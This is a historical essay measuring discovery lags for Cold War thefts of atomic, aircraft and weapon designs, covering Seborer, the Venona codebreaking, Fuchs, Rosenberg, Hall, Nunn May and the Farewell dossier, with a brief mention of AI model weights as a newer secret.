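# How long victims took to discover the theft of weapon and aircraft designs

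## What it means to discover a theft, and when the clock starts and stops

A country steals military designs when it secretly obtains the drawings, test results or manufacturing methods behind another country's weapons and aircraft. The thief may be a spy on the staff or an intruder in a computer network. The best-known example is the atomic bomb. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a device similar to the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki four years earlier. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) names four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that built the American bomb. The public learned the name of the fourth only in 2019.

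Victims of weapon and aircraft design theft have often found out years later, and often not from their own guards. Some learned of it from a decoded enemy message or a defector. Others recognized their own work in a rival's weapon or found traces of an intruder in a computer. The length of the delay and the reasons for it matter to anyone with a secret that a thief can copy. Model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, are among the newest of these secrets. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

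### Why the owner sees no gap

The owner of a stolen design may not notice the theft, because the original can still be in its place. Someone can photograph a blueprint and put it back in the drawer, and the owner will find everything in order the next morning. *Theft of Commercial Trade Secrets*, a chapter of a US Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, explains that under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 a person can steal a secret by sketching, photographing, downloading or transmitting it, and that many of these methods leave the original with its owner while reducing or destroying its value. Memorizing a secret, such as a circuit design, also counts, and an inventory would not show anything missing.

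A spy at wartime Los Alamos could steal information without disturbing much. Carr (2020) reports in *Oscar Seborer* that Ralph Carlisle Smith, the laboratory's head of security, recalled in 1956 that wartime staff could leave a safe open as long as someone with access to the records kept an eye on them. A technician who read a page there and remembered it would have left the safe as he found it.

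The evidence therefore has to come from people who know of the theft or from traces of the copying. Counterintelligence, the work of thwarting foreign intelligence services, includes finding this evidence and catching spies. One valuable source is the defector in place, an official who stays in his post while secretly passing documents to the other side. Another is the walk-in, a person who approaches an intelligence service unasked and offers information. In computing, investigators look for exfiltration, the copying of data out of the owner's network or premises without permission. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* uses the word in its older sense among spies, for a rescue operation that brings a person out of danger.

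### The dates in a case

A well-documented theft has up to seven dates:

- First loss: the thief takes the first piece of the design.
- Last loss: the taking stops.
- Suspicion: someone on the victim's side first has a reason to think a theft occurred.
- Confirmation: the victim has evidence good enough to act on that a theft occurred. This is a lower bar than proof in court.
- Identification: the victim knows who took the material.
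- Scope known: the victim knows what exactly the thief took. This can come long after confirmation, or never.
- Public disclosure: everyone else finds out.

Almost any two of these dates could be used to measure how long discovery took, and the results can be decades apart. Comparing cases requires using the same two for each. The discovery lag is the time from the first loss of a design to the victim's confirmation that it was stolen.

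The clock starts at the first loss because the damage begins as soon as the other side can use the material. Counting from the last loss would understate the lag for victims of long-serving spies. If a man stole for twenty years and his employer caught him on the day of his last theft, the lag would be zero. The clock stops when the victim knows that a design is gone. Suspicion is hard to date without hindsight, and public disclosure depends on what governments choose to release. Identifying the thief is a reasonable alternative end point, but a victim who knows about the loss can change its plans without knowing who was responsible.

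### Oscar Seborer, 1944 to 1955

The case of the fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, shows how far apart the dates can fall. Seborer, a New Yorker who had studied electrical engineering, joined the Army in October 1942. The Army assigned him to the Special Engineering Detachment, which supplied technically trained soldiers to the bomb project, and sent him first to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. According to Carr, the senior historian at Los Alamos, Seborer arrived at Los Alamos on 21 December 1944. His group worked on the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators, and he also helped with measurements for the first nuclear test. He left the Army in early 1946, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021).

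Nobody knows on which day Seborer first passed something to the Soviets. For the Los Alamos material, his arrival and discharge set the limits.

By August 1949 he was a civilian engineer at a Navy sonar laboratory in Connecticut, and its commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk because of his association with communists. Within weeks a review board overturned the decision and asked for further investigation. The historians Klehr and Haynes (2019), who reconstructed the case from FBI files in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, found no sign of espionage in his security reviews. Since the complaint had nothing to do with stolen secrets, it does not count here as the first suspicion of theft. Counting it would cut the time to suspicion from ten years to under five.

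Seborer resigned from his next Navy job in June 1951. On 3 July he sailed for Europe with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife Miriam and her mother. The four crossed into the Soviet bloc in 1952 and lived under the name Smith, first in East Germany and later in Moscow.

The FBI got its first hint from Jack Childs, a veteran American communist it had recruited as an informant. In November 1954 Childs went to Toronto with Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. Needleman spoke privately with a Canadian party official just back from Moscow, and afterwards Childs heard the Canadian ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer". The FBI's New York office reported this to headquarters on 21 December 1954, exactly ten years after Seborer arrived at Los Alamos.

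Klehr and Haynes treat a name to spell as the first indication of espionage, but it is weak evidence and looks suspicious mainly because of what Needleman said later. In August 1955 he told Childs that the Seborers had fled when "trouble started" in 1951. In September he added, "Oscar was in New Mexico—you know what I mean", and an FBI microphone in his office picked up the conversation. In late November he wrote four names on a piece of paper, noted beside Oscar's that he had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper. A stricter reader could date the first suspicion to September 1955.

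The best date for confirmation is late November 1955, when FBI officials judged that Needleman had admitted to espionage with the Seborers and opened an investigation. Identification came at the same time, because the FBI had the name before it knew of a crime.

The evidence still depended very heavily on one indiscreet lawyer. Documentary support became public only in 2009, in the journalist Alexander Vassiliev's notebooks of extracts from the archives of the KGB, the Soviet security service. In one extract, a 1947 message, KGB headquarters asked its officers in America to find "Godsend", one of three brothers and a former source at Los Alamos, and to see whether he could return there. Seborer had applied for a civilian post at Los Alamos in May 1947 and withdrawn a month later. He fits the description closely, but the notebooks never give Godsend's real name, and the message is not among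 those that American codebreakers read in Venona, their programme to decrypt Soviet cables.

Luck played a large part in this discovery. Needleman brought up the Seborers because no word had come from them for three years and he was worried. If Moscow had let them write home, this spy might still be known only by his code name. The example illustrates what statisticians call right truncation, which means that a case enters the data only if it has already been discovered.

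| From | To | Time elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First loss (21 December 1944 at the earliest) | Suspicion (December 1954) | up to 10 years |
| First loss | Confirmation and identification (late November 1955) | up to 10 years 11 months (the discovery lag) |
| Last loss (early 1946 at the latest) | Confirmation | at least 9 years 8 months |
| Suspicion | Confirmation | 11 months |
| Seborer's departure (July 1951) | Confirmation | nearly 4 years 5 months |
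| First loss | Scope known | still open in 2020, after 75 years |
| Confirmation | Public disclosure (September 2019) | 63 years 10 months |
| First loss | Public disclosure | up to 74 years 9 months |

These figures cover only Los Alamos, and the true lag may be longer. Klehr and Haynes see circumstantial evidence that Needleman's ring worked for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, before the KGB took it over in 1945. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of a GRU officer, Arthur Adams, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge, where Seborer was then working. Another GRU agent at Oak Ridge, George Koval, could just as well have supplied them. But if they came from Seborer, the first loss dates from 1944 or earlier, and the FBI knew secrets were leaking, and had a sample of what he stole, about ten years before it heard his name.

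### The scope that nobody established

In September 1956 the FBI tried to measure the damage by asking the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear weapons, to check a set of statements about wartime Los Alamos. The request reached Smith, who saw only fragments of the FBI's report and complained that a correct statement might look wrong out of context. He did not remember Seborer, but he thought someone with even limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have worked out the principle of the implosion bomb from information in Z Division, the weapons-assembly division where Seborer had ended up.

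Researchers without access to the closed files have learned little more. Carr found no evidence of what specifically Seborer stole, so estimates of the damage depend on what Seborer could have seen. In January 2020 the *New York Times* argued that he probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr, using the same documents, ranks him about level with David Greenglass, an Army machinist, and far below the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The laboratory gave technicians only the information their tasks required, and Seborer would have known nothing about producing plutonium or enriching uranium. Carr's argument is stronger, but it concerns what Seborer was supposed to see, and Carr grants that a thief would probably have tried to get more.

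The Soviet evidence conflicts on how much Seborer contributed. Needleman spoke of the bomb's formula, and the brothers told him they would face execution if they ever went home. Yet in its 1947 message, the KGB described their group as hardly used. The Soviets gave Seborer the Order of the Red Star in 1964. Klehr and Haynes infer from the award that his contribution was of some consequence, but Carr calls it fairly common.

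### What the victim knew and what the public knew

The FBI had known about this theft for almost 64 years when newspapers reported it in 2019. Dating the discovery from those reports would wrongly suggest that the United States had missed the theft for 75 years. The FBI kept silent largely to protect Jack Childs and his brother Morris, the two informants at the centre of an operation called SOLO. Between 1958 and 1977 the brothers made nearly 60 trips to communist countries as envoys of the American Communist Party, reporting to the FBI after each one.

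Almost everything the FBI knew about Seborer came from Needleman's talks with Jack, so an open investigation would have shown Needleman that Jack was the informant. Agents instead used a 1952 letter as a pretext for a few discreet interviews. In it, a worried niece of Miriam's mother had asked the State Department about her missing aunt. Needleman had not been prosecuted when he died in 1975, and Klehr told Carr that this was mainly because of the risk of exposing Jack.

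The FBI hid the brothers from the rest of the government as well. *Running SOLO* (Klehr and Haynes, 2022) describes how the FBI kept the files in a separate room and refused to tell the State Department anything that would indicate its source. In 1964, when a newspaper column threatened to expose the operation, the FBI drew attention away from the brothers by forging a letter that framed William Albertson, a New York party leader, as an informant.

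Even so, protecting informants explains less than half of the silence. The *Washington Post* named the Childs brothers in September 1981, about 26 years after the FBI confirmed the theft. The FBI did not release the files containing Seborer's story until 2011, 30 years later. Those pages, a few dozen among tens of thousands, went unnoticed for eight more years until Klehr and Haynes published.

Public dates therefore overstate how long a victim was unaware of the theft, sometimes greatly, and are best treated as an upper limit. Like spy agencies, companies may keep a discovery secret, in their case for fear of alarming investors and customers.

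Internal records are better evidence, but their writers had interests too. In December 1955 an FBI official assured Clyde Tolson, assistant to the director J. Edgar Hoover, that the Bureau was "not vulnerable" over any delay, because the earlier loyalty investigations had found communist connections but no hint of espionage. That seems true, but the Bureau also had reason to put it on file, since getting its first warning late would excuse its late response. When Klehr and Haynes wrote in 2019, almost none of the FBI's or CIA's files on the Seborers after 1956 were public, apart from scraps in the SOLO papers. The FBI may have learned what Seborer took and never released that information.

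## Decoded Soviet cables and the atomic spies

Three of the four known spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Theodore Hall, were discovered because American codebreakers learned to read Soviet cables from the war years. An informant led the FBI to the fourth, Oscar Seborer. Soviet offices in the United States reported to Moscow by ordinary telegraph, and the American government acquired copies, according to OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The Army had been collecting the cables since 1939 but could not read any part of a KGB message until the summer of 1946.

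### The cipher and its flaw

A KGB clerk encrypted a message in two steps. He looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and wrote down its number. Then he added random digits to each number from a one-time pad, a booklet that only he and his counterpart in Moscow held. His counterpart subtracted the same digits and looked up the results in the codebook. The method is unbreakable if no one reuses a page of the pad, because every string of digits is equally likely and a number in the telegram could stand for any entry in the codebook.

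The KGB's printers introduced the flaw by printing some pages twice. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, suspects they did this under wartime pressure as the German armies approached Moscow, and says the Soviets distributed the duplicates so cleverly that their own clerks did not notice. NSA's *VENONA* gives the number of duplicate pages as about 35,000.

In an invented example, two clerks use the same pad number, 4718, for different words. They add digit by digit without carrying, so 9 plus 7 gives 6.

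| | First message | Second message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codebook number | 0950 | 2231 |
| Pad number | 4718 | 4718 |
| Number in the telegram | 4668 | 6949 |

An analyst who subtracts the first telegram number from the second, again digit by digit, gets 2381. Subtracting the codebook number 0950 from 2231 gives the same result, because the pad number cancels out: (a + k) − (b + k) = a − b. The analyst still does not know either codebook number, but if he guesses that the first is 0950, a common one, the second must be 2231. A correct guess produces plausible numbers in both messages, and a wrong one usually produces nonsense in at least one of them.

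The analysts first had to find the pairs. The NSA, which later took over the Army's codebreaking, dates the start of the work to 1 February 1943. That day Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher until a few weeks earlier, began working on the cables at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. The analysts sorted thousands of telegrams and found five cipher systems, which turned out to belong to the Soviet trade offices, the diplomats, the KGB, the GRU and naval intelligence.

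In November 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock made the first break in the Soviet trade messages. A year later Cecil Phillips, Genevieve Feinstein and Lucille Campbell broke into another cipher without knowing it was the KGB's. Feinstein had worked out that the clerks were sending a few digits from each one-time pad page unencrypted. If the same digits appeared in the same position in two messages, the clerks had used the same page for both.

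### Rebuilding a codebook nobody had seen

Removing the pad digits left numbers from a codebook that Arlington Hall did not have. Meredith Gardner, who had taught German and Spanish at the University of Akron, began reconstructing the codebook in 1946, using how often each number occurred and where it appeared in a message. NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*, a chapter of a formerly secret history, traces his progress from his own notes. When he started, his colleagues had isolated about 2,000 codebook numbers, half of them doubtful, and had meanings for about 20.

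On 31 July 1946 Gardner made out his first phrase, English words spelled in Russian letters. Five days later his superiors moved him to Bulgarian messages, and he did not return until 4 November. In his first two weeks back he proposed 86 new meanings, of which 82 proved right. In mid-December he solved the part of the codebook that clerks used for spelling out foreign words. This helped a great deal because the New York office sometimes quoted whole documents in English.

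On 20 December 1946 Gardner read part of a cable that the New York office had sent two years earlier. It listed 17 scientists working on the atomic bomb, including Hans Bethe, Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi. December 1946 is a reasonable date for the first suspicion from the cables, though the list did not show that a design had been stolen, and the defector Igor Gouzenko had already revealed Soviet interest in the bomb in 1945.

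Gardner and his colleagues eventually recovered more than 8,400 of the book's 10,000 entries. Phillips later estimated, very roughly, that the whole programme spent up to one person-year on each translation.

### How much they read

Benson, in *The Venona Story*, the NSA's short history of the programme, gives the share of messages that analysts could read, at least in part:

| Messages | Share read |
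| --- | --- |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% (23 of nearly 1,300) |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% (over 200 of about 1,300) |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, Washington to and from Moscow, 1943 | about 50% |

Codebreakers never read the KGB and GRU's New York messages from 1939 to 1941. How much they could read from each year depended mostly on how many duplicate one-time pad pages were in use. In 1942 there were very few, and the codebook of that period was also harder to reconstruct.

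A spy's chance of exposure therefore depended on when and where he worked. Fuchs spied in England first, and the codebreakers had almost no cables between London and Moscow from those years. Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, told Phillips that he had ordered the British copies destroyed because nobody could solve them. The codebreakers could detect Fuchs only after he moved to New York, where his reports passed through the local KGB office. Analysts could read about half of that office's cables from that year, a larger share than for any other office or year.

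### Matching cover names to people

The KGB used cover names even inside its enciphered messages, so reading a cable often didn't reveal who the spy was. Sometimes the codebreakers happened to read the cable in which an officer first proposed a recruit by his real name, or could trace a stolen document. In spring 1947 Gardner read two cables quoting secret War Department papers supplied by sources called ROBERT and PILOT, and an Army intelligence officer found the originals. The FBI made most identifications by comparing personnel files with what the cables revealed about a spy's job, travels and family.

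The FBI started about nine months after Gardner read the list of scientists. In about September 1947, Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence told the Bureau's liaison officer that the Army had begun to break Soviet espionage messages, and asked for every Soviet cover name in the FBI's files. The Bureau sent about 200, which apparently included none of those Gardner had been reporting.

The FBI agent Robert Lamphere and Gardner began their regular partnership only when they met on 19 and 20 October 1948. The Army had been unsure who should see the material, and for a time the head of Arlington Hall personally controlled Gardner's reports. Gardner recalled being ordered to withhold his results even from colleagues whose work supported his own.

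### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain in 1933, began spying in 1941. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* cites Soviet files that date his recruitment to August and his first delivery to September. He went to the United States with a group of British scientists. He worked in New York on separating uranium, then at Los Alamos on the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium.

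Fuchs appears in the cables first as REST and later as CHARLES. Dombey (2010), *A review of Atomic*, sets out the clues to his identity. A KGB officer's cable of 15 June 1944 mentioned a report from REST numbered MSN-12. The MSN reports came from the British scientists in New York, and Fuchs had written number 12.

Rudolf Peierls, the senior British theorist at Los Alamos, was another obvious suspect. He knew about both uranium separation and implosion, and his wife was Russian. But in November 1944 a KGB officer reported that CHARLES had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had visited a laboratory in Chicago on official business at that time, while Peierls had stayed at Los Alamos.

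Accounts differ on whether investigators had Fuchs's name before the Soviet bomb test of 29 August 1949. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* places the decisive decryption weeks after the test, and Dombey dates the positive identification to September. The NSA's longer internal history (Benson, 1995) gives 25 August, four days before the test, citing briefing notes that Oliver Kirby, the head of the Russian section, wrote at the end of 1949. A secret memo written the following summer by the Armed Forces Security Agency, which ran the programme by then, also gives August (AFSA, 1950).

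The internal records are closer to the event and probably right about the date of the first match. September may be when the British finished checking it. Either way, the identification came far too late to slow the Soviet bomb.

British investigators questioned Fuchs in December 1949. They could not show him the cables, and Dombey notes that neither British nor American courts would have admitted them as evidence, so the case depended on a confession. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and police arrested him in early February.

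Fuchs was identified just under eight years after his first delivery and arrested about eight years and five months after it. The implosion design was stolen later. On 10 April 1945 Moscow told its New York office that information on the bomb from CHARLES (Fuchs), including how to set it off with explosives, was of great value, so he had passed on that material at least four years and four months before he was identified. The theft may have been confirmed somewhat before Fuchs was identified, since analysts broke most of the relevant cables in 1948 and 1949, but the records do not give a closer date.

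Fuchs kept spying in the meantime. After returning to England in 1946, he headed the theoretical physics division at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre, and passed on information about the hydrogen bomb.

### One arrest leads to the next

Fuchs had given his American material to a courier he knew only as "Raymond". The cables contained a cover name for the man and some details about him, and Fuchs remembered that the courier knew chemistry. Lamphere recalled that the description seemed to fit about two million Americans, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. In May 1950 Lamphere went to London to question Fuchs in prison, and on 22 May Fuchs picked out a photograph of Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist.

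Gold confessed after FBI agents found a map of Santa Fe in his home. He had been carrying stolen industrial information to the Soviets since 1935, so some of the thefts were up to 15 years old by the time he confessed. He had also collected material in New Mexico from Greenglass, the Los Alamos machinist. Greenglass confessed in June and implicated his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer who recruited his friends as spies. The FBI arrested Rosenberg in July and his wife Ethel in August. The couple denied everything, and the government executed them in 1953.

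About five months passed between Fuchs's confession and the naming of Rosenberg, but the codebreakers had been reading about Rosenberg for three years. In the summer of 1947 Gardner reported a spy called ANTENNA, later LIBERAL, whose wife was named Ethel, was 29 and had been married for about five years. These details evidently did not make the spy simple to identify, although OSTI's history says they did. In April 1948 Gardner wrote that it "would seem possible to identify him", but on 23 June 1950 Lamphere still listed the name as unidentified. Four days later he added a page saying that ANTENNA was probably Julius Rosenberg.

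A partly read cable may explain some of the delay. The message, dated 5 May 1944, contained ANTENNA's description of Alfred Sarant, a friend he wanted to recruit. It described a 25-year-old communist who had worked in an Army laboratory and then at Western Electric, and Gardner thought this was ANTENNA himself. The FBI spent part of the delay considering another engineer, Joel Barr, who belonged to Rosenberg's group but was not its leader.

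Gardner and Kirby both remembered Army intelligence naming Rosenberg in 1948. The NSA history accepts their account, but Lamphere did not believe it, and no document supports it. Kirby's own notes from late 1949 still list Barr as the candidate. June 1950 is therefore the safer date for Rosenberg's identification.

Confessions also exposed people whom the codebreakers had missed. AFSA's memo describes Morton Sobell as the only active member of the ring who did not appear in the cables, and attributes his arrest to information from Gold. The chain of confessions stopped at Rosenberg, and without his testimony investigators had no basis for arresting or even questioning their suspect for another cover name, CHESTER.

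### Jets, radar and fuzes

Besides the atomic bomb, Rosenberg's group targeted American jet aircraft, radar and rockets, according to Benson. This doesn't show that the group obtained them, and the cables are better evidence of who was spying than of which drawings they took. The NSA dates the exposure of one member, the aeronautical engineer William Perl, to between 1948 and 1951. Since most of the readable New York cables are from 1944, his theft of aircraft secrets probably took between four and seven years to discover.

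Rosenberg's theft of a proximity fuze is easier to date. The fuze uses radio to explode a shell near its target. Alexander Feklisov, his KGB contact, wrote in his memoirs that Rosenberg gave him a complete fuze in late December 1944. Greenglass testified in March 1951 that Rosenberg had told him about stealing one. If both are right, the theft went undiscovered for at most about six years and three months. Feklisov wrote long after the trial and may have known the testimony, so his account is not fully independent.

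### Theodore Hall, known but never charged

Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he offered his services to the Soviets in October 1944, while on leave in New York. Investigators did not have to work out his identity from a cover name, because the KGB's New York office had spelled out his real name in a cable of 12 November. By then he had handed over a report on the laboratory and named its key staff, and in December he delivered information on the plutonium bomb.

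By August 1950 the authorities knew this. AFSA's memo names Hall and his friend Saville Sax as sources, places both at the University of Chicago, and explains that the FBI could not arrest them because the cables were the only evidence against them. Using the cables in open court would have revealed the codebreaking. Fuchs and Gold had confessed, but Hall did not, and Gold had never been Hall's courier, so he could not identify him.

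Smithsonian magazine adds that Gold's identification of Greenglass turned the investigation away from Hall. That may be true of the search for Gold's second contact at Los Alamos, but it cannot be the whole reason, because AFSA still listed Hall as a spy two months after Greenglass confessed.

Hall moved to England in 1962 and worked as a biophysicist at Cambridge. The public learned of his spying after the NSA began releasing the cables in July 1995, more than 50 years after he started and about 45 years after the government found out. He died in 1999.

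### What set the delay

The table measures each lag to identification, because the surviving records seldom date confirmation separately.

| Loss | Date of loss | Identification | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuchs, first British material | September 1941 | 25 August 1949 | just under 8 years |
| Fuchs, uranium separation report | by 15 June 1944 | 25 August 1949 | at least 5 years 2 months |
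| Fuchs, implosion design | by 10 April 1945 | 25 August 1949 | at least 4 years 4 months |
| Hall, report on Los Alamos | October or November 1944 | by 22 August 1950 | under 6 years |
| Greenglass, first material | winter of 1944–45 | June 1950 | about 5½ years |

In Fuchs's case, the delay seems to have depended on the pace of codebreaking, not on security at Los Alamos. The laboratory's guards did not catch him, and neither did a deliberate check in Britain. Dombey reports that on 23 January 1947 the British security service told the Home Office it would investigate Fuchs and Peierls and open their mail, apparently because both were German refugees. Fuchs still had his job at Harwell two and a half years later. He was identified fairly quickly once analysts had read the REST cables.

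The claim is weaker for Rosenberg. His cover name appears in a cable of May 1944, Gardner reported it in July 1947, and Lamphere matched it to him in June 1950. Codebreaking accounts for a little over three of those six years. Investigators spent nearly three more identifying him, and a confession finally led them to him.

Codebreaking was also slower than it had to be. In June 1947 the Army had 66 people working on all Soviet diplomatic traffic, and it had taken Gardner off the KGB codebook for three months just as he was starting to read it. More staff and earlier cooperation with the FBI might have saved a year or two. Detection would still have come long after the thefts, because analysts did not read any KGB message until more than a year after the war.

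Better guards at Los Alamos might have caught a spy in 1944 or 1945 without the cables. Instead, the thefts stayed hidden until the decoded cables exposed them, and the cables could be decoded only because the Soviets had printed duplicate key pages by mistake. Without that error, Fuchs might have kept his post at Harwell for many more years.

### Moscow's agents inside the programme

The Soviets knew about the codebreaking before it produced much. In late 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a former KGB courier, told the FBI that in 1944 the KGB had learned something about the American effort. OSTI's history dates Moscow's discovery to 1949, when Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, arrived in Washington and began receiving summaries of the translations. Bentley's account and the case of William Weisband both show that Moscow knew earlier.

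Weisband, a Russian speaker who had reportedly been a KGB agent since 1934, worked in Arlington Hall's Russian section from 1945 and helped Gardner. Moscow could change its ciphers and warn its agents, but it could not get back the telegrams the Americans had already copied.

The cables also helped expose Weisband, through the theft of an aircraft secret. Kirby's notes from late 1949 mention Jones Orin York, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop who had spied for the KGB. Investigators then found that Weisband had once been York's handler. On 12 April 1950 the FBI told the head of the Army's codebreakers about Weisband. By then he had been in the Russian section for about five years and three months.

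## Defectors and informants who exposed Soviet collection

The Venona cables exposed spies of the 1940s. Western governments learned of later thefts mostly from defectors and informants, who came forward anywhere from a few months to several decades afterward.

### Igor Gouzenko and Alan Nunn May

One of the shortest delays came at the end of the war. Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected on 5 September 1945 with more than a hundred documents. Some concerned a source code-named ALEK, who was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the atomic research laboratory in Montreal. A GRU officer had contacted him earlier that year, and by August he had given the officer a written report and small samples of uranium. Nunn May confessed in February 1946, and police in London arrested him in March.

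Gouzenko's documents exposed the Canadian thefts within months. Some later accounts say Nunn May was helping the Soviets in Britain as early as 1942, which would make the lag about three years. Security at the Montreal laboratory did not affect the timing of the discovery. Gouzenko defected because his superiors had ordered him home to Moscow and he did not want to go.

### Directorate T and Line X

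The KGB reorganized its theft of Western technology in 1970. It created Directorate T for science and technology and called the directorate's officers abroad Line X. Soviet weapon designers requested particular documents and devices. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, compiled the requests into lists, set aside money for each item and divided the work among the KGB, the GRU and the East European services, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The Commission allowed more than 50,000 roubles, or about $140,000, for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle.

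Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving at the time, and American companies were opening their doors to Soviet visitors. Gus Weiss, then a White House official working on technology exports, recalls the visits in *Duping the Soviets* (1996). About a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leaders of the Soviet computer industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they made a legal request to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the tour, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

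### "No evidence" and nobody looking

A few officials, including Weiss, began to suspect that these episodes were part of a plan. The Soviets had already copied the American B-29 bomber and a Rolls-Royce jet engine after the war, and two engineers from Julius Rosenberg's spy ring, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, had helped found the Soviet microelectronics industry.

Weiss and his colleagues asked the people who set priorities for American intelligence to look into Soviet collection. Weiss remembers that the answers included "no evidence" of a grand design, "no requirements and no interest" and "no sources".

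Intelligence agencies collect against a list of requirements, and in the early 1970s technology theft was not on it. So nobody had the job of recruiting a source who knew about the theft, and without a source there was no evidence to justify adding it to the list. Because the agencies were not looking, the lack of evidence did not show whether theft was taking place.

According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), the doubters formed a private circle of about 30 technologists, scientists and intelligence analysts, which Weiss called the American Tradecraft Society. It grew out of a phone call in which Helene Boatner warned Weiss about a visiting Soviet computer delegation and told him she would lose her job if her managers knew she had called.

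Weiss's account deserves some caution because he was one of the people whose warnings were ignored. But the intelligence agencies agreed with him about the neglect. In the CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), which the agency's director, William Casey, sent to the Senate that October, they admitted treating the subject as "a secondary priority, at best".

By the end of the 1970s the United States had some evidence of Soviet collection. Under President Carter the CIA reported that computers sold by the West were ending up in Soviet defence plants. In the late 1970s a former East European intelligence officer described how Moscow directed its allies' collection and which technologies it wanted most. The CIA mentioned this officer in a public paper of April 1982, which the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues*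 (1982) reprints. A much better source appeared in 1981.

### Vladimir Vetrov's documents

That source was Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970. Oleson writes that Vetrov crashed a car while drunk near the end of his posting, and that a French friend, Jacques Prévost, helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. Prévost worked for the electronics firm Thomson-CSF and had ties to the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service. Vetrov then went home to a job in Directorate T evaluating the material Line X sent in, which let him see the whole operation.

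In 1980 he contacted Prévost and offered to spy for the DST. He was disillusioned with Soviet life and perhaps bitter about his career. He avoided France's foreign intelligence service because he believed the KGB had penetrated it. From the spring of 1981 he passed documents to the wife of a French military attaché by swapping shopping baskets with her in a Moscow market.

President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov, code-named Farewell, at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and France then gave Vetrov's material to Washington. It came to 4,000 documents according to Weiss, or 4,000 pages according to Oleson. The material identified more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and provided more than 100 leads on people those officers had recruited. It also showed that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-fourths of its collection requirements. Weiss wrote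 that reading it made his "worst nightmares" come true.

According to the Pentagon's 1985 paper, collectors met about a third of the Military-Industrial Commission's requirements each year, a lower rate than Weiss's. The two figures may be compatible, because Weiss's covers only Line X and unmet requirements could stay on the list. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requirements every year, they would have met about 70% of any year's list after three years (1 − (2/3)³).

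The KGB did not know about the leak, so the Americans could exploit it. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to Casey that the CIA supply Line X with products it was looking for, altered to pass inspection but fail later. Weiss credits the operation with putting faulty chips in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. He offers little documentation, and the operation was his own idea. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X's work in Europe collapsed.

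The KGB took more than two years to discover that Vetrov had been spying for France. He stabbed a man to death in Moscow and wounded his mistress, and at first the authorities treated him as an ordinary murderer. Weiss places the attack around January 1982, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) dates it to November. According to the magazine, the KGB worked out that he was a spy only in the autumn of 1983, with the mistress's help. It then executed him.

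### One programme and thousands of thefts

The United States took about 11 years, from 1970 to 1981, to get documentary proof of the programme, but the discovery lag for an individual design could be much shorter. When Vetrov's papers arrived, a theft by Line X in 1970 might have gone undiscovered for 11 years, and one early in 1981 for only a few months. If the thefts had been spread evenly over the period and the papers had revealed all of them, the average lag would have been five and a half years. Collection was growing, which would make the average shorter.

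But the papers cannot have revealed all of them. A report that a requirement has been met may show the victim that a design is gone but not who took it. Vetrov's directorate was also only one of several collectors. In five Soviet industries, including strategic missiles and radar, the GRU probably met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

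The CIA reported in an April 1982 paper that Soviet aircraft designers had "ordered" documents on Western aircraft and received them within a few months. The documents included plans and drawings of the C-5A, a giant American military transport. The Soviets got these early in the plane's development and later used them to help design a new cargo plane. The C-5A first flew in June 1968. If the drawings were taken before then, nearly 14 years or more passed before the public learned of it. The CIA did not disclose when it had found out.

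Other examples in the 1982 paper rest largely on resemblance. The Soviet Il-76 transport looked like the American C-141, the new Soviet radar plane was strikingly similar to the American AWACS, and the SA-7 anti-aircraft missile had many features of the American Redeye. The CIA acknowledged that the Il-76 was not an identical copy. Engineers solving the same problem can arrive at similar shapes, so these cases are weaker evidence of theft than the C-5A case.

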